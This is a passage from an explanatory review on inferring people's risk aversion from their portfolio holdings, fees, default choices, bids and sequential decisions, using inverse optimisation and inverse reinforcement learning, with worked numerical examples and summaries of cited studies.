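But he may not have considered such fine adjustments. If he compared just three ready-made portfolios, with 20, 60 and 100 per cent in stocks, and chose the middle one, his choice shows only that his γ is between 1.9 and 3.9.

### Expected returns and risk aversion

The formula requires the man's expected return, which his account doesn't record. If he expected 8 per cent instead of 5, the same holding implies a γ of about 4.1. Under the share rule, μ/γ equals wσ², so his holding fixes only the ratio of the two unknowns. A cautious investor who expects high returns can therefore hold the same portfolio as a bolder investor who expects less.

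Watching the investor hold 60 per cent in stocks for ten years wouldn't show which explanation is right. A jump in volatility wouldn't either, because if his forecast stayed the same, he would cut his stock holding by the same amount under both explanations.

The difference matters when an agent relies on its own forecast. Suppose the agent expects 5 per cent and assumes that the man does too, so it keeps 60 per cent in stocks. If he expected 8 per cent, his γ is 4.1, and he should hold only 37.5 per cent in stocks at the agent's forecast.

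Doubt about a forecast can also look like risk aversion. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) considers an investor with γ = 1 who estimates the return on stocks from past data and then allows for error in the estimate. The investor's holding matches that of someone with no doubts and a risk aversion of

γ = τ / (τ − 1.96)

Here τ is the Sharpe ratio (expected excess return divided by volatility) times the square root of the number of years of data. The formula gives 1.76 with US data from 1926 to 2026. With 40 years of data and the same Sharpe ratio, it would give about 3.2, and with fewer than 19 years the investor would hold no stocks. This investor would take more risk if given more data, but someone who has no doubts and simply dislikes risk would not.

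### Separating the two

One solution is to offer a choice with known odds. Suppose the man could put all his savings into a product with equal chances of gaining 30 per cent or losing 15 per cent. He would value it as much as a certain gain of 1.5 per cent if his γ were 2.6, but as much as a certain loss of 1.6 per cent if it were 4.1, in which case he would rather keep his money in cash. The stakes have to be large, because someone who thinks in terms of total wealth is almost risk neutral about a $100 gamble at either value of γ.

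*InvestAlign* (2025), a project on training language models to imitate investors who follow others, measures risk aversion directly, using gambles with known odds. It asks participants what probability of winning a given amount would make the gamble exactly as good as a smaller sure amount. If someone needs a 60 per cent chance of $100 to give up a sure $50, their coefficient of absolute risk aversion, ν, is about 0.008 per dollar. The project measures herding with a separate coefficient, which is sensible because a person who copies a friend's portfolio would otherwise appear to share the friend's attitude to risk.

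An agent could also ask for the user's forecast and put it into the formula. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) compared investors' survey answers with their accounts. Investors held only about 0.7 percentage points more in stocks for each extra percentage point of return they expected, according to the NBER summary *How Strongly Do Expectations about Returns Affect Portfolio Choice?* (2019). With a γ of 2.6 and a volatility of 18 per cent, the share rule predicts 12 points more.

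This weak response would badly mislead a learner that relied on the formula. Suppose everyone has the same risk attitude, and someone who expects a 5 per cent return holds 60 per cent in stocks. If the stock share rises by 0.7 percentage points for each extra point of expected return, someone who expects 3 per cent holds 58.6 per cent, and someone who expects 8 per cent holds 62.1 per cent. The formula gives a γ of 1.6 for the person who expects 3 per cent and 4.0 for the person who expects 8 per cent, so optimists appear far more risk averse than pessimists.

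Giglio and colleagues also found that changes in investors' beliefs don't predict when they trade, but do affect what and how much they buy or sell when they do. An agent should therefore ask for a forecast when the user places an order, rather than match today's forecast to a holding from two years ago. It can't guess the forecast from the user's age or income, because demographics explain only a small part of the differences in investors' optimism.

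### Learning from fees

A third solution is to use something that changes the return by a known amount without changing the person's forecast, such as a fund's fee. If the fee is f, the share rule becomes w = (μ − f) / (γσ²), so a change in the fee changes the holding by an amount that depends on γ but not on μ.

Suppose the man's stock fund raises its annual fee by half a percentage point. If he cuts his holding from 60 to 54 per cent, his γ is 0.005 / (0.06 × 0.0324), or about 2.6, and he must have expected 5 per cent. If he cuts it only to 56.25 per cent, his γ is 4.1 and he expected 8 per cent.

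Egan, MacKay and Yang (2021), in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?*, applied this idea to about 70,000 American workplace retirement plans, known as 401(k)s, from 2009 to 2019. In an investor's best portfolio, each fund's expected return, after its fee and above the safe rate, equals γ times the risk that one more dollar in the fund would add. The researchers estimated γ from differences in fees, then worked out the expected returns that would explain the holdings. A company might charge more for a fund because investors are optimistic about it, so the researchers used only the part of each fee that they could predict from the same company's fees on other kinds of fund.

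The average γ was close to 4. In 2019, the estimates for employees of the truck maker Rivian and the sweet maker Jelly Belly were similar, at 3.5 and 3.3. But Rivian's employees appeared to expect a large Vanguard stock fund to return 8.09 per cent, while Jelly Belly's appeared to expect only 4.45 per cent. A learner that assumed both groups expected the same return would have wrongly attributed the effect of Jelly Belly employees' lower expectations to risk aversion. Across all the plans, differences in beliefs explained twice as much of the variation in holdings as differences in risk aversion.

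These estimates describe groups, because the data contain only each plan's total holdings and the main model assumes that everyone in a plan has the same γ. The model also treats any other reason for liking a fund as a belief about its return. A single user may see one or two fee changes in ten years and may not notice them.

### Hidden wealth, limits and defaults

Even with the right forecast, the learner has to know what the holding is a share of. Suppose the man's app contains $20,000, with 60 per cent in stocks, and he expects 5 per cent:

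| What the app doesn't show | His γ |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 2.6 |
| He thinks volatility is 25 per cent | 1.3 |
| He has $60,000 in a bank account | 10.3 |
| He has a $60,000 pension, all in stocks | 1.7 |

The last two rows assume that he thinks about all his savings together. If he thinks about the money in the app separately, the learner should leave out his other accounts. Few people seem to take everything into account. Egan and colleagues found that investors behave as if they ignore the risk to their wages.

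Limits on borrowing hide differences between bold investors. Under the share rule with these returns, anyone whose γ is below 1.54 would borrow money and hold more than 100 per cent in stocks. If the app doesn't allow this, they will all stop at 100 per cent, so an all-stock portfolio gives only an upper bound on γ. A holding of zero is harder to explain, because under the rule anyone who expects stocks to beat the safe account would hold at least a few.

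Many people hold no stocks only because they never changed the default investment. Choukhmane and de Silva (2024), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, studied this using the records of 4 million employees in more than 600 American retirement plans. Some employers had changed their default from a money market fund, which holds no stocks, to a fund with a large share in stocks. The researchers compared people hired just before and just after such a change. They also studied employers that had previously required new staff to sign up for themselves.

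Of the people who started in the money market fund, 42 per cent moved into stocks within a year. Only about 5 per cent of those who started in stocks moved out completely. The two groups had no reason to differ in their attitudes to risk, so most of the difference in their holdings must come from inertia. Choukhmane and de Silva estimate that 94 per cent of these investors would hold stocks if changing a portfolio took no effort.

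They then fitted a model of saving over a lifetime. Without a cost for changing a portfolio, the model implied a γ of 19 for people who had to sign up for themselves and about 2 for those who started in stocks. With an adjustment cost equivalent to $156, it fits both groups with a γ of 2.54. With μ at 5 per cent and σ at 18 per cent, the share rule puts 8 per cent of a person's savings in stocks for a γ of 19 and 61 per cent for a γ of 2.54. An agent that mistakes a default for a choice could therefore keep a fairly ordinary investor almost entirely in cash.

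The same problem affects investors who once made an active choice. If stocks rise by 40 per cent and the man does nothing, his holding drifts from 60 to 68 per cent, and his estimated γ falls to about 2.3. The learner should give most weight to the man's holdings on the days he set them himself.

### Inverse portfolio optimisation

The simple formula covers only one asset, but real portfolios may contain hundreds. Inverse optimisation extends it to a whole portfolio by looking for the risk attitude that would make the investor's holdings the best choice.

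Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, assume that an investor chooses the portfolio x that minimises

½xᵀQx − r cᵀx

Here x lists the share of money in each asset, Q contains the variances and covariances of the returns, and c contains the expected returns. Risk tolerance, r, is 1/γ, so the man with a γ of 2.6 has an r of about 0.39. The investor can't hold a negative amount of any asset.

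At the best portfolio, each asset's contribution to risk equals r times its expected return, unless a limit gets in the way. An investor who holds none of a stock might have wanted to bet against it, so a zero holding gives only an inequality. Yu and colleagues build these conditions into the learning step. After each new portfolio yₜ, the learner chooses the r that minimises

½(r − rₜ₋₁)² + (λ/√t) × (squared distance between yₜ and the best portfolio for r)

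The first term keeps r near its previous value, and the second pulls it towards a value that explains the new portfolio. Suppose the learner's estimate starts at 0.30, λ is 1 and the new portfolio is the man's 60 per cent holding. The estimate moves to 0.37, most of the way to 0.39, the value that explains this holding. Dividing by √t makes later portfolios move the estimate less.

The researchers first created portfolios from known values of r and recovered those values almost exactly. This shows that the calculation works when investors behave as the model assumes. In a harder test, they used nine portfolios that a reinforcement learning system had managed from April 2019 to December 2020. Each contained 10, 50 or 100 stocks and had a target return of 10, 20 or 30 per cent a year. Unlike the investor in the model, the system planned over many periods, but the estimates of r were still generally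 higher for portfolios with higher targets.

The order of the estimates was more reliable than their values. Three of the nine estimates swung sharply when markets fell in March 2020. Portfolios with more assets also tended to have lower estimates of r, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to how the formula scales with the number of assets. A learner comparing a customer who owns 10 stocks with one who owns 100 could therefore mistake an effect of the formula for a difference in caution.

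The second study used ten years of quarterly holdings from seven mutual funds. Together the funds owned 2,236 different assets, too many for the method to handle directly, so the researchers grouped them into 11 industries or five statistical factors. Ranking the funds by their average estimated r gave roughly the same order as ranking them by beta, a standard measure of how strongly a fund moves with the market.

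A fund with a high beta holds riskier stocks, so this agreement may show only that the method ranked the portfolios by risk, not that it measured their managers' attitudes. Two of the funds track the S&P 500 index, and their estimated r ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 over time (a γ of 5 to 2). Their managers buy whatever is in the index, so the changes in r must come from the index and from the market data that the researchers fed into the formula, including expected returns calculated as averages of past returns.

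Wang and Yu (2021), in *Robo-Advising*, tried to learn the expected returns, c, as well as the investor's risk tolerance, r. Because r and c appear only as a product, their method alternates between them, holding one fixed while it estimates the other. This makes the calculation manageable, but the holdings still can't determine r and c separately. Doubling r and halving every expected return leaves the best portfolio unchanged, so the estimates depend partly on the starting guesses.

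Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, add trading costs and a dislike of companies with poor environmental or social records. They prove that a learner can identify risk aversion together with a cost for each asset if market conditions vary enough to change which assets the investor holds and the learner fixes the scale of the estimates. In simulations, they recovered trading costs accurately but environmental and social preferences only partly. The proof assumes the learner knows the investor's expected returns. Their formula subtracts each asset's cost from its expected return, so an investor who avoids tobacco shares on principle looks the same as one who expects them to do badly.

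### A robo-adviser that can ask

Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, designed an automated adviser that doesn't have to rely on old holdings. Each month it either chooses a portfolio for the investor or asks the investor to choose one. Asking takes up the investor's time, which the researchers value at 0.08 per cent of the investor's savings, based on an hour's work at $29.51 and an average account of $37,500.

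The investor's true risk aversion, θ, can differ between calm and volatile markets. It is half of γ, because the formula here subtracts θ times the variance. When asked to choose a portfolio, the investor acts on a value that varies from one choice to the next, with θ as its average. From each choice, the adviser works out which value would make the chosen portfolio the best one, and it averages these values. Once it has a set number of answers for one kind of market, it stops asking in that kind of market and invests on its own.

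An investor's risk aversion, θ, can be inferred from their portfolio only if each portfolio is the best choice at just one value of θ. Alsabah and colleagues point out that this holds if the share in stocks always falls as θ rises. It fails for investors who would like to borrow to buy more stocks but can't, since they all put 100 per cent in stocks.

They prove that, with high probability, the adviser does nearly as well as one that knew θ from the start, in all but a limited number of months. This number grows with the answers the adviser needs in each market, which is at most

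1 + 4v / (δd²)

Here v is the variance of the investor's mistakes, d is the gap between neighbouring candidate values of θ, and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. In the main simulation the mistakes were spread evenly up to 3 on either side of θ, so v was about 3.1, and the gap was 0.1. For a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives almost 25,000 answers.

The simulated adviser asked only five times in each market and still did well, because small errors in θ cost the investor very little. After five answers, its estimate of θ is typically off by about 0.8. In the medium-volatility market, an investor with θ = 4 should hold 53 per cent in stocks. An adviser that estimates 4.8 will choose 44 per cent, which costs the investor the equivalent of about 0.005 per cent a month, one-sixteenth of the cost of asking another question.

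Within two years, the adviser did almost as well as one that knew θ. It also beat an investor who chose a portfolio alone every month, even when choosing cost the investor nothing, because the adviser averages over the investor's past mistakes while an investor choosing alone keeps making new ones. The comparison used simulated investors, so it shows what follows from the assumption about mistakes but doesn't test whether real investors fit that assumption.

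### When mistakes don't average out

Suppose an investor whose risk aversion is θ = 4 always chooses as if θ were 5. No number of choices will reveal this, because an unbiased investor with θ = 5 would make the same ones. Alsabah and colleagues note that their analysis extends easily to investors who consistently misjudge their own risk aversion, but the adviser would need to learn the size of the bias from other evidence.

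Recent experience is one likely source of shared errors. *How return and risk experiences shape investor beliefs and preferences* combines brokerage records with monthly surveys and finds that good returns make investors expect higher returns, see less risk and become more willing to take it. The simulated adviser asks its questions in the first months it spends in each kind of market, and these markets last about a year on average. The five answers it receives will therefore often come from a single run of good or bad months and lean the same way, so averaging them would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

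Part of the lean may also come from forecasts. Suppose the man with a γ of 2.6 has had a good year and now expects 8 per cent instead of 5, so he moves 96 per cent of his savings into stocks. An adviser that still assumes 5 per cent will conclude that his γ has fallen to 1.6. The adviser in the model can't detect this mistake, because it assumes that the investor shares its view of the market.

An investor's mistakes can bias the estimate of risk aversion even when the average holding is right. Suppose an investor who should hold 50 per cent in stocks chooses 30 per cent half the time and 70 per cent the other half. The average estimate of risk aversion, θ, is too high because θ is proportional to one divided by the share, so the adviser would settle on 42 per cent. When market conditions are the same, the adviser could reduce this error by averaging the shares instead. It could reduce the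 other errors by spreading its questions over several years and asking for a forecast each time.

### Learning from bids

Auctions pose a similar problem, because a seller's minimum price depends on both their risk aversion and the item's value to them, just as portfolio holdings depend on both risk aversion and expected returns. Suppose a seller has one possible buyer, who is equally likely to be willing to pay any amount up to $100. A higher minimum price brings in more money if the item sells but makes a sale less likely. A risk-neutral seller who has no use for the item should set the minimum at $50. A seller with a γ of 0.5 who values the item at $12.50 should also set it at $50, because the effect of risk aversion, which lowers the best price, cancels the effect of valuing the item, which raises it.

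If we know what the item is worth to the seller, we can work out γ. *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions* (Gimenes, Qi and Srisuma, 2025) shows when this can be done with real bids, without assuming a particular formula for what buyers will pay.

Qian and Yu (2026) estimate risk attitudes and valuations together in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, using more than 9,000 experimental markets in which buyers and sellers could change their offers at any time. The experimenters had told each buyer what a unit was worth to them, so the researchers could check their estimates against these known values.

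They first trained a neural network on the recorded offers to simulate the market. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial buyer that plans over a whole session in this simulation. The artificial buyer maximises the certainty equivalent of its total profit, using the utility function with coefficient ν from the insurance studies. Finally, they searched for the valuations, and a single ν for all buyers, that made the real bids most likely. On average, their estimated valuations were off by 22.6, compared with 56.6 for the best other method they tested.

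Assuming the wrong risk attitude distorted the estimated valuations. With ν set to −0.025, which describes someone who would value an even chance of $40 or nothing at about $25, the estimates were fairly accurate. With ν set to +0.025, which lowers that value to about $15, most estimates were too low. A cautious buyer bids close to their valuation to make sure of a purchase, so the method estimated from a $90 bid that the item was worth about $100. A buyer who likes risk might bid $90 for something worth $200, hoping to get it cheaply.

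The better fit doesn't prove that these buyers liked risk. The method assumes that they expected the market to develop as it did in the simulation, and a cautious buyer who expected prices to fall would also have bid low.

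## Inferring risk attitudes from sequences of decisions

The artificial buyer in Qian and Yu's simulated market planned over a whole session, because a bid made now affects which bids make sense later. A person's trades and purchases often affect their later choices too. Someone who spends all their cash on a stock today can't buy a cheaper one tomorrow, so we can't judge today's purchase without considering what they expected to happen tomorrow.

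Suppose a woman has $500 for a trip and buys a flight today for $300, which leaves her with $200. If she had waited a day, the fare would have been $200 or $400, with equal chances. There is also a train for $320, which she would have taken if the fare had risen, so waiting would have left her with $300 or $180. If she knew about the train, only a risk aversion γ of at least about 7.2 explains why she didn't wait. A learner that ignored the train would calculate that waiting would have left her with $300 or $100, the same on average as buying, and could conclude only that her γ is at least 0.

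The train was a worse deal than the flight she bought, so we learn nothing directly about her attitude to risk from her rejecting it. The train still matters because having it as an option made waiting safer.

### States, actions and the value function

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state. The woman's state is the day, the fare and her budget. Her actions are to fly, take the train or wait. Her reward, which arrives when she books, is the utility of the money she has left. The value function V(s) is the highest expected total of rewards she can get from state s onwards:

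V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and the discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

We can find these values by working backwards. If her γ is 2, her utility function is −1/x. Tomorrow she would fly if the fare were $200, for a utility of −0.0033, and take the train if it were $400, for −0.0056. Without discounting, the value of waiting is the average of these two utilities, −0.0044. Buying today gives −0.005, so with γ = 2 she should have waited.

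To allow for imperfect choices, the learner applies the softmax rule to Q instead of to immediate payoffs. Unchosen actions still appear in the denominator, but each one's term now depends on what would have followed it. The learner needs a model to predict this, because the record covers only what followed the chosen actions.

Learners usually assume rational expectations, meaning the person's beliefs about what happens next match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust warn that this is a strong assumption, and that methods that avoid estimating the probabilities still make it implicitly. When the reward is obvious, a learner can infer beliefs instead. In one study they describe, economists assumed that professional tennis players serve only to win the game, and inferred the players' beliefs about their chances with different serves.

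### Searching for a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from recorded actions. The learner starts with a candidate reward function, solves for Q and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be. It then adjusts the reward function and repeats the process until those actions are as probable as possible. In a version that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as money spent and hours travelled. If the simulated traveller spends more on average than the real one, the learner increases the penalty on spending. It stops when the simulated and real averages match for every feature.

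Ziebart's 2008 version counted the randomness of the world along with the randomness of the person's choices, which biased the model towards risk seeking. The 2010 version removed this bias but still treats people as risk neutral about their total reward. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

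Economists had worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their model, the person always takes the best action, but each action's value includes a random part that only the person can see. In the AI researchers' model, the person gets a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Rawat and Rust show that, under a standard assumption about the random parts, both models give the same softmax probabilities and the same equation for the value function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that records of states and actions cannot distinguish the two models. The economists' interpretation seems more natural for an investor, who has little reason to value unpredictability for its own sake.

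### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Under the softmax rule with a sensitivity of 1, the probabilities π(a | s) of the person's actions satisfy

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Behaviour therefore reveals how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state itself is. Even a learner that knows β and every transition probability is missing one number per state. We can choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

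r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

without changing the person's behaviour at all. The new reward pays the expected value of h(s′) in advance, when the person acts, and takes h(s′) back one step later. AI researchers call this potential-based reward shaping.

Suppose a man chooses between a biotech fund and a savings bond. The fund is equally likely to have a good year, worth 10 to him, or a bad year, worth 0. The bond is worth 4. The fund's Q is 5, so he picks it 73 per cent of the time. A second reward function gives him 5 for owning the fund, however it performs. This is the first function with h equal to 10 for a good year and 0 elsewhere, and it also predicts that he picks the fund 73 per cent of the time.

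If the chance of a good year falls to 20 per cent, the fund's Q falls to 2 under the first function and he picks the fund only 12 per cent of the time, while under the second his choices don't change. A learner that has recovered the wrong function will fail in a new market, just as a behavioural clone might.

In an extreme case, the learner can use log π(a | s) as the reward. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly and gives every future the same value, so the learner has only cloned the person's policy.

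Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot then failed completely under a training method whose reward depended on the original conditions, but learned to crawl under one that tried to separate the reward from the shaping term. But the proof that this separation works assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on the state, so it doesn't cover investments, whose outcomes are uncertain.

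A learner can remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In a study of people who read serialised fiction online, for example, researchers assumed that abandoning a story earns a reward of zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the record perfectly but predict badly when conditions change. The learner can also determine the reward, up to a constant, by observing the same person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. Watching the man after the odds fell to 20 per cent would show whether he cares how the fund performs.

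When the choices involve money, it is more natural to assume that the reward is the money itself. This rules out the possibility that a man likes owning the fund for its own sake, but the learner then has to represent his risk attitude in some other way.

### Assuming that the person is risk neutral

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to be more willing to gamble if they already have €1,000.

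Suppose a man first has an equal chance of winning nothing or €1,000. He then chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays nothing or €150 with equal chances. He maximises the expected square root of his total winnings, so his γ is 0.5. If he won nothing in the first step, the gamble is worth €37.50 to him and he takes the €50. If he won €1,000, the gamble is worth about €74 to him and he takes it.

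Suppose a learner assumes that he is risk neutral and leaves his winnings out of the state. In its data, he takes the €50 half the time. Under the softmax rule, options he takes equally often must be equally good. Since the gamble pays €75 on average, the learner infers that the €50 is worth €75 to him, as if he got a €25 bonus for choosing it. If the €50 came from an account at his bank, the learner would have attributed his caution to a liking for the bank, and an agent using the learned reward function would leave his money there even if another bank offered an equally safe €60.

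Adding his winnings to the state would improve the predictions, but the learner would still need a bonus of more than €25 when he has nothing and less than €25 when he has €1,000. Applying a curved utility function to each payment separately doesn't work either. With a square-root function, the €50 has a utility of about 7.1 and the gamble has an average utility of about 6.1, so the model predicts he takes the €50 in both cases.

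Agents that work alongside people can make similar errors. Smith and Zhang (2025) warn in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* that an agent's model of its partner may fail in risky situations if it assumes the partner is rational. They use a version of prospect theory to let the agent adapt.

### A utility function for total winnings

Lazzati and Metelli apply the utility function to the total instead. In their model, the person follows the policy, or plan of action, that maximises

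E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

Here H is the number of steps, each r is the reward at one step, and U is any continuous function that increases with the total. The rewards describe the task, and the curvature of U describes the risk attitude. Learning the rewards and the risk attitude together is the hardest version of the problem, and the paper leaves it for future work. The paper assumes that the learner already knows the rewards, which is reasonable when they are sums of money.

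If the outcome of every action is certain, U makes no difference, because everyone prefers a larger total. Otherwise, the best action can depend on how much the person has already earned. The learner therefore adds the running total to the state, so it can work backwards as before. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the method rounds rewards to a grid.

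Even a perfect record of behaviour in one environment usually fits many utility functions. If we set U(0) to zero, the man's choice with nothing in hand shows only that U(50) is at least half of U(150). Lazzati and Metelli prove that two functions can explain the same behaviour but share no best policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost perfect under one function can be far from the best under the other.

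Records from several environments narrow down the possible utility functions. Suppose the gamble pays €150 with probability q, and we raise q until the man switches from the sure €50. Then U(50)/U(150) equals q, which is about 0.58 if U is the square root. Repeating this with other sure amounts gives other points on the curve. The paper proves that a learner can identify U exactly from the person's best policies for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities, given at least three states, two actions and two steps. No real record comes close to this, but a varied one can still rule out many functions.

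The paper provides two algorithms. One of them, CATY-UL, tests a candidate function. For each environment, it estimates the expected utility the person achieved and the highest expected utility possible. It accepts the function if the total shortfall across environments is below a chosen threshold.

TRACTOR-UL searches for a function that passes this test. It starts with a guess, finds the best policy for that guess and compares the policy's distribution of total winnings with the person's. It then lowers U at totals the policy reaches more often than the person does, and raises U at totals the person reaches more often. Finally, it makes the smallest correction needed to keep U increasing and not too steep. If the first guess is a straight line, the best policy for the man with nothing in hand is to gamble, but he always ends up with €50. The algorithm therefore raises U(50) and lowers U(150),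 which bends the line into the curve of a cautious person.

The paper's guarantee for TRACTOR-UL assumes a number of recorded sequences roughly proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed shortfall. Halving ε therefore takes about sixteen times as much data.

### Fifteen people in a five-step game

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their laboratory how they would play a game with five steps and four levels. At each step, a player could stay put and earn €0, €30, €100 or €500, depending on the level. A player could also earn nothing and have a one-in-three chance of moving up. The third option was to earn double but, above the lowest level, have a one-in-five chance of moving down. The researchers asked each person what they would do in various situations, which differed in the level, the step and the amount already won.

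Ten of the 15 people changed their action depending on how much they had already won. A model that leaves winnings out of the state can't reproduce this. However, the money was hypothetical, and asking about different winnings may have encouraged people to vary their answers.

The researchers also measured how well four utility functions explained the answers. A lower shortfall means the person came closer to the best policy for a given function.

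| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Straight line (risk neutral) | 28% |
| Square root (risk averse) | 13% |
| Square (risk seeking) | 45% |
| Each person's own curve, from questions about single gambles | 22% |

The measure itself produces part of this ranking. Someone guaranteed half the highest possible amount has a shortfall of 50 per cent with the straight line, 29 per cent with the square root and 75 per cent with the square, whatever their attitude to risk. The figures are therefore weaker evidence of risk aversion than they seem.

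The personal curves came from eight questions, such as what chance of €5,000 would be as good as a sure €30. The square root still had a lower shortfall for 12 of the 15 people. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude to a single gamble throughout a five-step plan, and that the square root may happen to suit this game and do worse elsewhere. For two participants, every function had a shortfall of 1 per cent or less, so their answers are almost no evidence of their risk attitudes. When the researchers ran TRACTOR-UL on one participant's answers, the curve it found depended partly on the starting guess.

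Unlike a brokerage account, the game also has a clear starting point for counting winnings. An investor who starts counting afresh each month will become cautious again on the first of the month, while one who counts from the day he opened the account may grow bolder for years. A learner that uses this model needs the date from which the investor counts.

### Acting when several functions fit

Most existing methods pick one of the functions that fit and act as if it were correct. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all of these functions. They developed the approach for reward functions, but it works equally well for γ.

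Suppose an agent knows only that its user's risk aversion, γ, is between 2 and 4, and that stocks return 4 per cent a year more than the safe account, with a volatility of 20 per cent. If the agent assumes that γ is 2, it will put half the user's savings in stocks, which costs the user the equivalent of 0.5 per cent a year if γ is really 4. If it assumes that γ is 4, it will put a quarter in stocks, which costs the user 0.25 per cent a year if γ is really 2. Putting 35 per cent in stocks keeps the cost to 0.09 per cent or less for any γ in that range. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large, the agent needs more evidence before it acts.

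### Risk measures

Other researchers describe risk attitudes with a risk measure, a rule that assigns a single number to a distribution of outcomes. One example is conditional value at risk, the average of a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For a gamble with equal chances of $100 or $25, the average of the worst 80 per cent is (0.5 × 25 + 0.3 × 100) / 0.8, or about $53.

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning in 2017 with a method that infers a person's coherent risk measure, such as conditional value at risk. According to Lazzati and Metelli, the method models people as ignoring their past winnings and assumes that the same chance events occur whichever action they take. Some later researchers replaced coherent risk measures with prospect theory, and others designed new situations to narrow down a person's risk measure.

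With a coherent measure, adding €1,000 to every outcome adds €1,000 to the value. Someone who applies such a measure separately to each decision will therefore make the same choice between the €50 and the gamble whether they have won nothing or €1,000. That doesn't fit the ten people whose answers depended on their winnings. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) explains that past winnings can matter if the person applies the measure once, to the total as seen from the start.

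A fixed list of measures can make learning easier. In simulations for *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm began to identify the right measure after about 100 choices, even though the simulated person chose the better option only 60 per cent of the time. In another test, when the person's true measure wasn't on the list, the algorithm became almost certain that a similar one was right. High confidence therefore shows only that one measure fits better than the others on the list.

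### Matching whole distributions

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also go beyond average returns by learning a distribution of possible rewards for each action, but they don't infer the person's risk attitude. Their method uses a criterion called first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every amount, it is no more likely to fall below that amount. Everyone whose utility increases with money then likes the dominant distribution at least as much, however cautious they are, so the criterion can't distinguish one γ from another. The researchers choose the risk measure themselves, by default the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

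Muni and colleagues criticised standard imitation methods but didn't provide an algorithm for copying risk-sensitive people. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* provides one that copies the person's whole distribution of total winnings. Like Lazzati and Metelli's method, it assumes that the learner knows the rewards. A later version, *Reformulating Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, describes the goal as minimising the Wasserstein distance. For sums of money, this is the average gap between matching outcomes when each distribution is sorted from lowest to highest.

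For example, if a man always ends up with €50, a model that imitates him by taking a one-in-three chance of €150, and otherwise gets nothing, would match his average winnings perfectly. The Wasserstein distance between their winnings is about €67, because the model ends up with €50 less than he does two thirds of the time and €100 more the rest of the time.

Matching the distribution still doesn't give the agent a utility function. If the odds of the gamble improve, the agent knows which distribution the man used to get but not which one he would now want. It could predict this with a learned utility function, but *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* reports that Lazzati and Metelli's approach to learning one imitates poorly when all the demonstrations come from a single environment. A trading history from a few calm years may amount to little more than a single environment.

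## Whether an inferred risk attitude describes the person

A γ of 2 may fit every trade a woman has made and still be a poor guide to what she wants. Her caution may depend on the amount of money at stake or the kind of decision, and some of it may come from mistakes she would want to correct.

### Real and hypothetical stakes

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested whether people's γ stays the same as stakes rise. They gave participants ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both gambles and rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer gamble four times and then switches. Someone who takes it six times has a γ between 0.41 and 0.68.

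The researchers then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. Some participants answered hypothetically, some played for cash, and many did both. In each cash round, the researchers drew one of the ten choices at random and paid out the result.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Safer choices, hypothetical | Safer choices, real cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not asked | 5.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
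| 90 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

If γ were constant and applied to the payoffs alone, the number of safer choices would be the same in every row. As the stakes rose, that number hardly changed when the money was imaginary, but people became much more cautious when it was real. Only 19 people faced the 50-fold stakes and 18 the 90-fold stakes, so the comparison at 20 times the original stakes is firmer. Of the 93 people who made those choices for both real and imaginary money, 44 were more cautious with real money and only 7 were less cautious.

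A constant γ wouldn't fit people's choices even if we counted their other wealth. A moderately risk-averse person who thinks in terms of total wealth would be almost risk neutral about gambles under $4, but about two thirds of participants were already risk averse at those stakes.

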